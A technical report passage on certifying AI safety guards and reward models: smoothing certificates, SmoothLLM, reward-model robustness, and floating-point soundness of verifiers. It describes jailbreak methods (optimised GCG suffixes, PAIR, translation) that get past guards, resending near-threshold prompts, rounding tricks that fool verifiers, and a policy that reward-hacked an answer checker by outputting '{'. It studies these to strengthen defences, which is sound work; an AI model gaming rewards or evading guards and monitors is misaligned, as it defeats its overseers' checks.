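Suppose β is 0.9, the guard flags 98% of the masked copies of a harmful prompt, and the threshold is a simple majority. Changing six tokens can lower the share of flagged copies by at most 47 points, to 51%, so the smoothed guard still flags the prompt. Changing seven could lower it to 46%, below the threshold. But with 90% of the tokens masked, a 20-token request keeps about two, and few guards could recognise the harm from those.

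Other versions use different noise. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced random token deletion, which extends the guarantee to edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *CERT-ED* (2024) extended the method to classifiers with more than two classes, and *AdaptDel* (2025) made the deletion rate adjustable. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, targets synonym substitutions.

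The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can compute g exactly. A 100-token prompt has about 10³⁰ possible masks, so the operator draws a random sample and calculates a lower confidence limit for g. Chen and colleagues used a million samples per prompt and a 99% confidence level. That level applies to each prompt separately, so the chance that at least one limit is wrong across their 50 test prompts could be as high as 40% if the errors are independent.

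### How many tokens smoothing can protect

Chen and colleagues certified a safety detector made by prompting GPT-4o. On AdvBench requests, the guarantee covered an average of 2.00 changed tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement.

Chen and colleagues masked only 10% of the tokens, so the probability of hiding any one changed token is 0.1. By the formula above, one change could then lower the flagged share by 90 percentage points, enough to overturn any majority vote. The certificate works because the threshold is 0.000046 instead of 0.5. A prompt right at the threshold would produce about one flagged copy in 22,000, so a live system would need tens of thousands of copies to detect it reliably. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certified radius to zero. They chose the low threshold using harmless prompts, but they have no independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

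Guarantees that cover more token changes may not be desirable for such short requests. Replacing two or three key tokens, such as an action and a target, often makes a harmful request harmless. Based on the researchers' annotation, the AdvBench requests could take an average of 2.12 changes before one more could remove the harmful meaning. The GPT-4o detector's guarantee is already close to that limit. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the guarantee for a Llama-3-8B detector reached only about 7. For longer texts, the noise becomes the main limitation.

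*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger radii, with a median of eight tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the prompt. These figures are wrong. If a single trigger word can fool a guard, an attacker can win the vote by changing one token, because the word will appear in 70% of the copies. The margin required in the theorem between the two verdicts is 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens, but the proof gives 2 − 2ρ. With one change and 70% of the tokens kept, ρ is 0.3 and the required margin is 1.4, which is impossible because a margin can't exceed 1.

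### The SmoothLLM certificate

SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a defence against jailbreaks, applies the same idea to the large model itself. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes a percentage of the characters in each, and collects the model's responses. A separate judge decides which responses are jailbreaks, and the majority verdict determines what the user receives. Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of the characters in an optimised suffix could cut its success rate below 1%.

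If each copy stops the attack with probability a, the whole defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) aᵗ(1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. More copies help only if a is above one half. Below that, a larger vote makes failure more certain. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a simple sufficient condition, under which ten copies need a to be at least 0.89 for a 95% success rate. The exact sum shows that about 0.70 is enough.

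The hard part is finding a. Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this and found that success rates decline gradually instead of dropping to zero. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that after k or more changes the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. For suffixes from GCG, a standard automated attack, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they fitted the curve

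success rate after k changes = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

If the operator accepts ε = 0.05, the curve gives k = 6. If SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random in a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, at least six of them fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so a is at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 0.93. With ten copies, the formula gives a success probability above 99.99%.

The formula behind that figure requires ε to hold for each suffix, but the curve shows an average over many suffixes. Suppose 95% of suffixes always fail after six changes and 5% always succeed. The average is still 0.05, but the 5% that resist the changes succeed in every vote, so the defence stops only about 95% of attacks. An attacker who finds a resistant suffix can keep using it.

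Chen and colleagues optimised 20-token suffixes through the entire defence, including its random changes. On the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 protected by SmoothLLM, 32% of 50 attacks avoided a refusal, meaning that the response contained no standard refusal phrase. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's model excludes attackers who adapt in this way. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also found that PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request persuasively, survives character changes better than GCG does, so an operator would have to estimate ε again for every new kind of attack.

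### Rewritten and translated prompts

Suppose the filter flags "How do I build a bomb?" and an attacker sends the question in French. Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only the English sentence with tokens added, so it doesn't apply to the translation. If the filter also flags the French version, the guarantee extends to that sentence plus any short suffix. Otherwise, erasing tokens is unlikely to help. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested erase-and-check on fluent jailbreaks such as role-play scenarios and found the same attack success rate whether 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt was erased.

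A larger smoothing radius can't solve this, because the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of meaning. A translation may change every token, but a guarantee that allows every token of a 20-token prompt to change covers all 20-token prompts, including the harmless ones.

### Comparison with proofs about weights

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it depends on | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
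| Proof about a classifier head | Every vector in a region | Relevant texts having vectors in the region | Certain, apart from rounding | One calculation before deployment |
| Erase-and-check | A harmful prompt plus up to d tokens | The filter flagging the original prompt | Certain | 21 filter calls per prompt for 20-token suffixes |
| Randomised smoothing | Every text within d token changes | The guard flagging enough noisy copies | Probabilistic | Up to a million guard calls to certify one prompt |
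| SmoothLLM certificate | Suffixes that resemble the measured ones | The estimates of k and ε | Probabilistic, if the assumption holds | Ten runs of the large model per prompt in the example |

Black-box methods therefore satisfy the first premise for guards that no weight-based verifier can handle, including 8-billion-parameter classifiers. A weight-based verifier runs once per guard, whereas erase-and-check makes extra calls to the guard for every prompt in the live system. A two-stage design can reduce the number of extra calls. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, only 5.5% of traffic reaches the text classifier, so 21 calls at that stage would average about 1.2 per exchange, roughly the same as running the classifier once on every exchange.

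The advantage is smaller on the second premise. Kezins and colleagues moved their verification from text to vectors because harmful behaviour has no natural specification over token sequences. Erase-and-check avoids writing one by using the filter's own classifications to decide which prompts count as harmful. It therefore can't reveal that the filter misclassifies prompts, and a filter that flags every prompt passes perfectly. A specification built from independently labelled examples can expose such mistakes.

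When a proof fails, a complete verifier returns a counterexample, which developers can study or train against. If smoothing fails to certify a prompt, it doesn't show whether an attack exists within the radius or where to look for one.

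## What can be proved about reward models

A safety classifier's mistake may let one harmful request through, but training can build a reward model's mistake into the large model. Reward hacking occurs when the model being trained, called the policy, raises its scores by exploiting errors in the reward.

Even a very rare error can take over. Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

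p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀(y) is its original probability and r(y) is its reward. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2 while every other answer scores 0. With β = 0.1, the exponential multiplies its weight by about 485 million, so the new policy gives the bad answer 99.8% of the time. A test on 100,000 ordinary answers would probably have missed it.

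Training finds a bad answer that the reward model scores highly only if the policy happens to produce it, or something similar that also scores well. But a long run samples a huge number of answers, and a proof about regions around known bad answers may not cover the ones it finds. To rule out reward hacking, a proof would have to cover everything the policy might produce during training, which nobody knows in advance.

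### How much of a reward model a verifier can handle

As with text classifiers, the first premise holds mainly for a reward model's head, which is usually linear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) built their reward models by adding a new head to the same language model they later trained. In the smallest, based on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia 1B, the head takes 2,048 features as input and has 2,049 parameters. Its score is r = w · h + b, where h is the backbone's feature vector, so the closed-form bounds for classifier heads apply.

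Nobody appears to have published an exact proof about a trained reward network. The nearest work, *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), is more abstract. It uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to certify that a learned reward model's preferences satisfy standard axioms of rational choice. But any model that gives each answer a single number already ranks answers completely and consistently, even if it scores gibberish highest. The theorem also assumes that the model fits the preference data, which someone would have to establish separately for a real network.

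### Properties worth having

A reward model has no threshold, so its scores matter only in comparison with each other. The most basic property is a stable ranking:

for every h₁ in H₁ and h₂ in H₂, r(h₁) > r(h₂)

Here H₁ is a region around a good answer's features and H₂ is a region around a worse one's.

A correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct training. Many methods sample several answers to the same prompt and compute each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the average is 2.5 and training should reinforce the last two. If the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 14, the order is still right, but the average rises to 5 and training now suppresses the third answer. A specification for training therefore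 needs to cover the sign of each advantage.

Bounded scores limit the damage from a single error. In the one-in-a-million example, capping rewards at 1 would reduce the bad answer's final probability from 99.8% to about 2%. A linear head on normalised features gives bounded scores for every possible text, because 2,048 freshly normalised features have a length of at most about 45. If the weight vector w has length 1, no answer can score above about 45 plus the bias. That is probably far above any legitimate score, so clipping the output would give a more useful bound.

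Developers may also want the score to ignore length and formatting. Adding blank lines or bold type shouldn't raise it. Length is harder to specify, because a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information. A reward model that gives every answer the same score would satisfy both properties, so they are useful only alongside a requirement that the model rank some answers above others.

### A ranking certificate for a linear head

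Suppose the head has weights w = (3, 4), and the better answer's features exceed the worse one's by (0.4, 0.2). The margin between their scores is

3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.0

The bias cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Since w has length 5, shifting one answer's features by a distance s changes its score by at most 5s. If both answers shift independently, the margin can shrink by up to 10s, so the answers keep their order as long as each shift is smaller than 0.2.

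This limit is exact. Moving the better answer's features by (−0.12, −0.16) and the worse answer's by (0.12, 0.16) shifts each by 0.2 and reduces the difference between them to (0.16, −0.12), which makes the margin 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If only one answer's features can shift, the limit doubles to 0.4.

Because of the embedding gap, the certificate doesn't show which rewrites of the two answers stay within 0.2.

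### How far the weights can change

Ono and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and certify how far the head's weights would have to change before an advantage changed sign. They reason that training could have produced many different reward models, so an update deserves less trust if a slightly different one would have reversed it.

The simplest training methods subtract a fixed baseline from the reward, and the radius is then

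Δ = |A| / ‖h‖

where A is the advantage. If the method subtracts the group's average, as the authors' main method Dr.GRPO does, the radius becomes

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector.

With the same weights and no bias, two answers with features (2, 1) and (1.6, 0.8) have rewards of 10 and 8, so the first has an advantage of 1 over the average. If the baseline is fixed at 9, Δ is 1/2.24, or 0.45. If the baseline is the group average, Δ is 4.47, because the first answer's features differ from the mean by only (0.2, 0.1). The second radius is ten times larger because a change of weights that lowers both rewards also lowers their average.

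The radius of 4.47 limits changes to the weights when the answers stay the same, while the ranking certificate's 0.2 limits changes to the features when the weights stay the same, so the two numbers can't be compared. Because reward hacking changes the answers, the weight radius doesn't directly bound it.

For changes to features, Ono and colleagues give a radius of |A| / ‖w‖. This radius is safe if the limit applies to the combined shift of all the answers in the group. If each of eight answers can independently shift by the full amount, the worst-case radius is 4/7 as large.

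The backbone's weights are uncertain too. Ono and colleagues derive an approximate radius for changes to all the parameters, based on the slope of the advantage, and prove that the head's radius is never smaller than this one. The head's radius can therefore overstate how stable the whole model is. When they added random noise to every parameter, answers with a larger head radius kept their sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. For noise added to the input embeddings, the correlation was 0.67. These results are average tendencies under random noise and don't certify the backbone.

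### Training with the certified radius

The resulting training method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by

1 − ε/Δ

With ε = 2, an answer with a radius of 4.47 keeps 55% of its advantage. If the radius Δ is smaller than ε, the factor multiplying the advantage is negative, and training pushes the answer in the opposite direction. Ono and colleagues set ε so that a chosen share of each batch's answers, between 10% and 50%, has a radius below ε. The method uses the radius as a measure of confidence and deliberately reverses many updates, although nobody has shown that their original sign was wrong.

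The experiments used a stronger "gold" model in place of human preferences to measure reward hacking. The gold model labelled the data for a smaller reward model, which was then used to train the policy. It also evaluated the policy's final answers. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table gives the share of answers that the gold model rated above a reference answer. The comparison column shows the best of three other methods for reducing reward hacking.

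| Task and policy | Before this training | Dr.GRPO | Best comparison method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

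SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and took almost no extra time. The largest gain, on Pythia 1B, comes mostly from avoiding a late collapse. Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. The researchers used the gold model to choose each method's settings, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. SignCert-PO also collapsed when the penalty for drifting from the original model was very weak.

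A certified sign is stable but may still be wrong. During SignCert-PO training on Pythia 1B, the reward model agreed with the gold model on only about 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

### Sharp peaks and flat errors

Fragile rewards may still be a useful warning sign. Ono and colleagues built a small example with eight possible answers, two of which exploited the reward model. Those two had the highest rewards but small radii, because their features were unusual.

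Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers. If the reward model's scores for two nearby answers differ by more than this limit allows, the model must be wrong about the difference in their true rewards. The researchers prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs, the larger the reward model's error must be. They also steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward.

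A certificate of bounded sensitivity could rule out such peaks completely. It wouldn't rule out regions where the reward is smooth but wrong, and Ackermann and colleagues don't rule these out either. Their theory also assumes that answers vary continuously, and they acknowledge that distance between texts is hard to define.

### How a policy fooled an answer checker

Answer checkers serve as reward models for problems with a known solution. They compare the policy's final answer with the correct one and give a reward if they match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compares checkers based on hand-written rules with checkers based on language models.

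The answers that the rules accepted were almost always correct, but the rules also rejected about 14% of correct answers. They can treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers, although a reward should not depend on format. The researchers therefore had a language model recheck the rejected answers, and used the combined verdicts to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

The second checker was at first an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model, and then a version fine-tuned for checking. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on a fixed test set. But after the policy had trained for about 450 rounds, the checker's rewards rose sharply, while those assigned by GPT-4o, an independent judge that agreed closely with human annotators, diverged from them and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{", or with long stretches of meaningless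 text, which the checker accepted as correct.

Huang and colleagues then attacked the checkers directly with 13 types of trick answer. The table includes two of these types and a third checker, xVerify-3B, which outputs a verdict without writing out its reasoning first. The accuracy columns cover only answers that the rules had rejected.

| Second checker | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted | Fooled by empty symbols | Fooled by misleading prefixes | Rewards during training |
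|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1.5B model | 68% | 49% | 23.6% | 21.7% | Stayed close to GPT-4o's |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 73% | 62% | 29.5% | 35.0% | Diverged after about 450 rounds |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's |

The ordinary model was easy to fool too, but the policy didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. A training run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound, especially if the next policy will be more capable.

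A local proof would probably have missed these failures. If the correct answer is 12, a developer might prove that the checker rejects everything near the wrong answer 13, but that proof wouldn't cover "{". For one problem, a developer could test every one-token answer with about 150,000 runs of the checker, but there are about 10⁵² possible ten-token strings, so testing them all is impossible. A developer could get a simpler guarantee by adding a rule that rejects any answer that isn't a valid mathematical expression. This rule blocks "{" whatever the language model outputs, although it doesn't stop tricks that contain a well-formed but wrong answer.

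The two 1.5-billion-parameter checkers also generate reasoning before a verdict. They have no linear head whose score determines the verdict, so even the ranking certificate doesn't apply to them.

### When finite-sample certificates are useful

Statistical guarantees avoid the problem of choosing a region because they apply to answers drawn from a real distribution. *VeriBound* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. ddkang's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* describes bounds for policies trained with answer checkers. These bounds cover new problems from the training distribution, but they don't certify the checker, so a policy that has learned to fool it by answering "{" might score just as well on new problems.

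In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) certify updates to the policy. They reason that shrinking a harmful update doesn't correct its direction, so the system needs to decide which updates to apply. A rule accepts each update, rejects it, or refers it to a second checker. The certificate limits the share of accepted updates that push the policy in the wrong direction.

If ρ is the highest acceptable share, the certificate has to show that

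E = (share of all updates that are accepted and harmful) − ρ × (share accepted)

is zero or less. The developer measures E on n updates with known correct labels and adds a margin for sampling error:

√(ln(3G/δ) / 2n)

G is the number of candidate rules and δ is the allowed chance of error. If the total is above zero for every rule, the system rejects all updates.

The margin shrinks slowly as n grows, so meeting a strict target takes a lot of data. The next table assumes a single candidate rule that accepts 40% of updates, a measured harmful share of 7% among the accepted updates, and a 5% chance of error.

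| Highest acceptable harmful share | Labelled updates needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 242 |
| 20% | 757 |
| 10% | about 14,200 |
| 8% | about 128,000 |

A few hundred labels are enough to guarantee that at most three in ten accepted updates are harmful, but that isn't very reassuring. An exact test based on the count of harmful updates would need only several thousand labels for the 8% target. However, the usual version of this test assumes that decisions are independent, and Hu and colleagues let them share a limited budget of appeals, so each decision can affect the next.

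One version of their paper reports that certificates with an 8% target held in 58 of 60 runs on school mathematics problems, with 41% of updates accepted and 7% of those harmful. It lists only 512 calibration examples, which makes the margin at least 0.063. Even a rule that accepted 41% of updates and made no mistakes would have a measured E of −0.033. Adding the margin brings this above zero, so the published test should have rejected every update. Unless the runs used far more labelled updates than the paper lists, these results aren't evidence that the certificate works at that target.

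The guarantee also expires when the policy changes, because the new policy produces different answers. Hu and colleagues require fresh labelled data and a new certificate each time, and they divide the allowed chance of error among all the certificates. Renewing an 8% certificate at each of 64 training updates would take about 258,000 labels per certificate, or 16.5 million in total. A developer with that many correct labels could train the policy on them directly, without relying on the imperfect checker.

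## Whether the proof holds for the deployed guard

A verifier checks a model file against a specification, but the guard that screens users' prompts is a program running on particular chips. The third premise is that a proof about the file also holds for the program. This premise can fail because the two differ, or because the verifier made a mistake and the property was never true.

### What has to match

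The three-weight probe from the discussion of classifier heads has weights 2, −1 and 0.5, a bias of −0.5, and a lowest logit of 0.3 over its certified box. A mismatch in any part of the system could leave a harmful prompt unflagged:

| Part | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining changes the bias to −0.9, so the lowest logit becomes −0.1 |
| Threshold | The operator raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, which requires a logit of 0.41 |
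| Preprocessing | The live system reads a different token, or rescales the activations differently |
| Backbone version | After fine-tuning, the same prompt gives x₁ = 0.4, but the box starts at 0.6 |
| Number format | The live system stores activations with fewer digits |
| Hardware and software | Another chip adds the same numbers in a different order |

The new bias or threshold makes the proved statement false. The statement remains true with a new backbone because it is only about vectors, but the prompts it was meant to cover may now have vectors outside the box. Rerunning the verifier on the probe wouldn't reveal this, because the result would be the same as before.

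### How rounding changes a score

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation. Language models commonly run in float32, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits, float16, which keeps about three, or bfloat16, which keeps about two.

Suppose a probe adds four contributions, 256, 1, 1 and −256, and flags the prompt if the total is above 1. The exact total is 2, so a verifier proves that the probe flags it. But between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, and it rounds 257 to 256. Adding from left to right gives

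256 + 1 → 256

256 + 1 → 256

256 − 256 = 0

and the probe misses the prompt. If the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, then 258, then 2 again, and the probe flags the prompt. On many graphics processors, the order depends on how many prompts the system processes together, so the same prompt can get either total.

For a linear probe, the error has a known limit. Whatever order the chip uses, the float32 error for d activations is at most about

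d × 2⁻²⁴ × Σ|wᵢxᵢ|

With 4,096 activations, this is 0.00024 times the sum. If the sum is 50, the error is at most about 0.012, so a certificate with a margin of 0.02 holds for any order of addition. Doing the whole calculation in bfloat16 would replace 2⁻²⁴ with 2⁻⁸, making the limit too large to be useful. Many chips avoid this by multiplying in bfloat16 and adding in float32.

### Verifiers that rounding has fooled

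Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for false proofs by MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses the commercial solver Gurobi. They started with images that two small classifiers labelled correctly and dimmed each one until MIPVerify's result was about to change. At the chosen brightness, MIPVerify certified that no allowed change to the pixels could alter the label, but it no longer did so when the brightness was lowered by less than one ten-millionth. They then took the image in the certified region that came closest to a different label and made tiny random changes to its pixels until rounding errors changed the classifier's label.

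They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the networks in PyTorch, a standard software library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image inside the certified region that the network mislabelled. One implementation, which uses a faster but less accurate algorithm called Winograd convolution, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the other four failed in 50 of their 256.

Ordinary images would fail much less often, because the search deliberately started at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. But Jia and Rinard also proved that if a continuous network is robust somewhere and doesn't give every input the same label, some inputs have a certified margin that is positive but arbitrarily small.

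CROWN was harder to fool. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones, because its looser bounds leave an unintended margin. To fool it, Jia and Rinard built a network with two output scores. In exact arithmetic, the first score is zero and the second is 10⁻⁷ throughout the region. For all five implementations, they found inputs where rounding pushes the first score above the second, which changes the label. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also used rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differed from what a complete verifier computed.

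A developer verifying its own guard has no reason to build such a network, but an operator that accepts outside suppliers' guards because they come with a certificate would be exposed to this trick.

### Probes under numerical noise

Rounding in the backbone also changes the activations that a probe receives. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, across batches of 4, 8 and 16 prompts, three number formats, four layers and four token positions. The 768 probes were linear or small ReLU networks. Some classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the others detected spam messages.

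Changing the configuration never moved a probe's accuracy on prompts by more than 0.47 percentage points. But accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions, so the study also compared verdicts one by one:

| Difference between the two runs | Verdicts changed, end of prompt | Verdicts changed, 20th generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in float32 | 0% | 0% |
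| Batch size, in float16 | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| float32 or bfloat16 | 0.117% | 4.37% |
| All comparisons | 0.076% | 2.76% |

The rates are higher during generation because rounding can change which token the model picks. With bfloat16, two runs that differed only in batch size had different 20th tokens for 25% of the inputs. At that position, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the tokens differed, compared with 0.15% where they matched. A monitor that reads an agent's output may therefore give a different verdict on a second run because the text is different.

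For probes that read prompts, these results are reassuring. At the bfloat16 rate, about 1,400 verdicts in a million would change with the batch size, mostly for prompts already close to the threshold. However, the two tasks are easier than detecting misuse, and production systems use larger batches. An attacker could also look for prompts close to the threshold and resend them until one gets through.

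The study's measurements suggest a safety margin of about 0.05R, where R is the length of the activation vector, though the study doesn't recommend one. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved Llama's activation vectors at the end of the prompt by a median of 0.013R, about a fifth of the 0.06R that David and colleagues measured for a missing space ten tokens earlier. The median is too small to use as a margin, because the vectors for half the prompts move further. In the earliest layer measured, no vector on any of the models moved by more than about 0.032R. Deeper layers were typically 1.6 times as noisy, and multiplying the two gives about 0.05R. In the worst case, though, a deeper layer was 6.4 times as noisy.

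For the three-weight probe, the longest vector in the box has a length of 1.47, and the weight vector's length is 2.29. A shift of 0.05R can therefore lower the logit by at most

0.05 × 1.47 × 2.29 = 0.17

The lowest logit is 0.3, so the certificate still holds, with a margin of 0.13. But it now depends on a measurement of the noise as well as on a proof.

Another option is to stop verdicts from varying with batch size. In float32, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. Some serving software also offers routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. These routines make a verdict repeatable, but it can still differ from the verdict exact arithmetic would give.

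Gemma's activations exceeded the largest number that the float16 format can hold, and most of the stored values became NaN ("not a number"). Under the standard rules for computer arithmetic, NaN is never greater than any number. A guard that flags a prompt when its score is above a threshold would therefore let through every prompt whose score was NaN, whatever the verifier had proved.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

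Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs of their own. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition:

| Verifier | Final place | Errors | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 13 | 955 | Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 | Sentence classifiers |
| nnenum | 11 | 58 | Sentence classifiers |
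| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 | Encoded logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 10 | Distorted digit images |
| SobolBox | 12 | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 6 | 1 | Encoded logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Planted counterexamples |

Many of these errors are not false proofs. For example, Agate produced invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out, according to its developer, who has since fixed it.

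A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but rounding complicates even this. In earlier years, the organisers accepted inputs that broke the specification by a small tolerance. One verifier could then prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" just outside the region. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ran it through a fixed version of the network software and sorted the results:

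- If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had reported a proof lost points.
- If the output violated the property only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample didn't count against anyone else's proof.

Suppose a guard's score must be above zero. A verifier finds an input with a score of −0.00003, but the reference software computes 0.00002 for the same input. This case falls into the second group because neither result shows what exact arithmetic would give.

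Nobody checked the proofs in a comparable way. A tool lost points for a false proof only if another tool found a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports UNSAT if the samples suggest that the property holds. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs and only two penalties. Most of those properties were probably true, but sampling did not prove them.

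The vision-transformer results show the same weakness. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark can't show which, because its designers removed the queries for which they found counterexamples.

Two other benchmarks address this by including queries whose answers the designers know. SoundnessBench has 60 queries, some with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties, found 45 counterexamples and made its only recorded error of the competition. NeuralSAT made eight errors. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Half of the puzzles have a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, got all 100 right.

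Vibecheck, the runner-up, also got all 100 right. On SoundnessBench, it proved 14 properties, found 39 counterexamples and left seven queries undecided. It had no recorded errors on any benchmark, although Claude Code wrote it, mostly using Opus 4.8. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people direct an AI to write, often without reading every line. The clean record is good evidence that the verifier is reliable, but it comes from testing rather than proof. A verifier written by Claude could also certify a guard that watches Claude, so an operator would want a way to check the result without trusting the verifier.

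### Proof logs

A verifier can record its reasoning in a log that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that developers then need to verify only the checker, which is far easier than verifying the verifier.

The toy guard with three ReLUs shows what a log might contain. When Reluplex split h₁, the score in the off case was f = h₂ − x₁ + 0.5, and a counterexample would need f to be zero or less. Since h₂ is at least 0 and at least x₁ − x₂, three inequalities would have to hold:

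0.5 − x₁ ≤ 0

0.5 − x₂ ≤ 0

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0

Adding the inequalities gives 1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The on case ends in the same contradiction. To check the log, a program only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility, that each inequality follows from the network and the specification, and that the sum is right.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes logs of this kind. If rounding has led the verifier to a false proof, the check fails in one of the cases and the user gets a warning. Researchers have also written a checker for Marabou's logs in Imandra, a programming language that lets them prove the checker itself correct.

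*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) uses a shorter proof format that several verifiers can produce. It lists the on/off cases but leaves out the sums. The checker builds a linear program for each case and uses Gurobi to confirm that the program has no solution. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT.

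The short format requires the user to trust Gurobi, which works with rounded numbers and was the solver behind MIPVerify's false proofs. Duong and colleagues suggest running several solvers as a safeguard. They also tested the checker's code with an automated tool, though only to a limited depth. The log doesn't contain the network's weights, so it is useful only with the exact model file.

Their tests covered 400 problems on 16 networks, with up to several thousand neurons and millions of parameters. Many probes and classifier heads are no larger than this. However, the checker supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, so it cannot check transformers or probes with attention.

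Logs also take up a lot of memory, and verifiers have to switch off some of their optimisations to produce them, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) makes proofs 37–82% smaller on average and cuts checking time by 30–88%.

Even so, a long search produces a long log. In the image test described earlier, the older verifier that solved linear programs took over two seconds per branch. At that speed, checking a log with 100,000 cases would take almost three days. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

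A linear probe doesn't need a log. Every floating-point number is an exact fraction, so anyone with the weights and the box can recompute the lowest logit without rounding.

### Arithmetic that keeps a proof sound

A verifier can protect its bounds from rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this way when it runs on an ordinary processor. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes such methods as correctly bounding the full-precision value (the result of exact arithmetic). In the bfloat16 example, that value is 2, so the proof would be correct even though the live probe computes 0.

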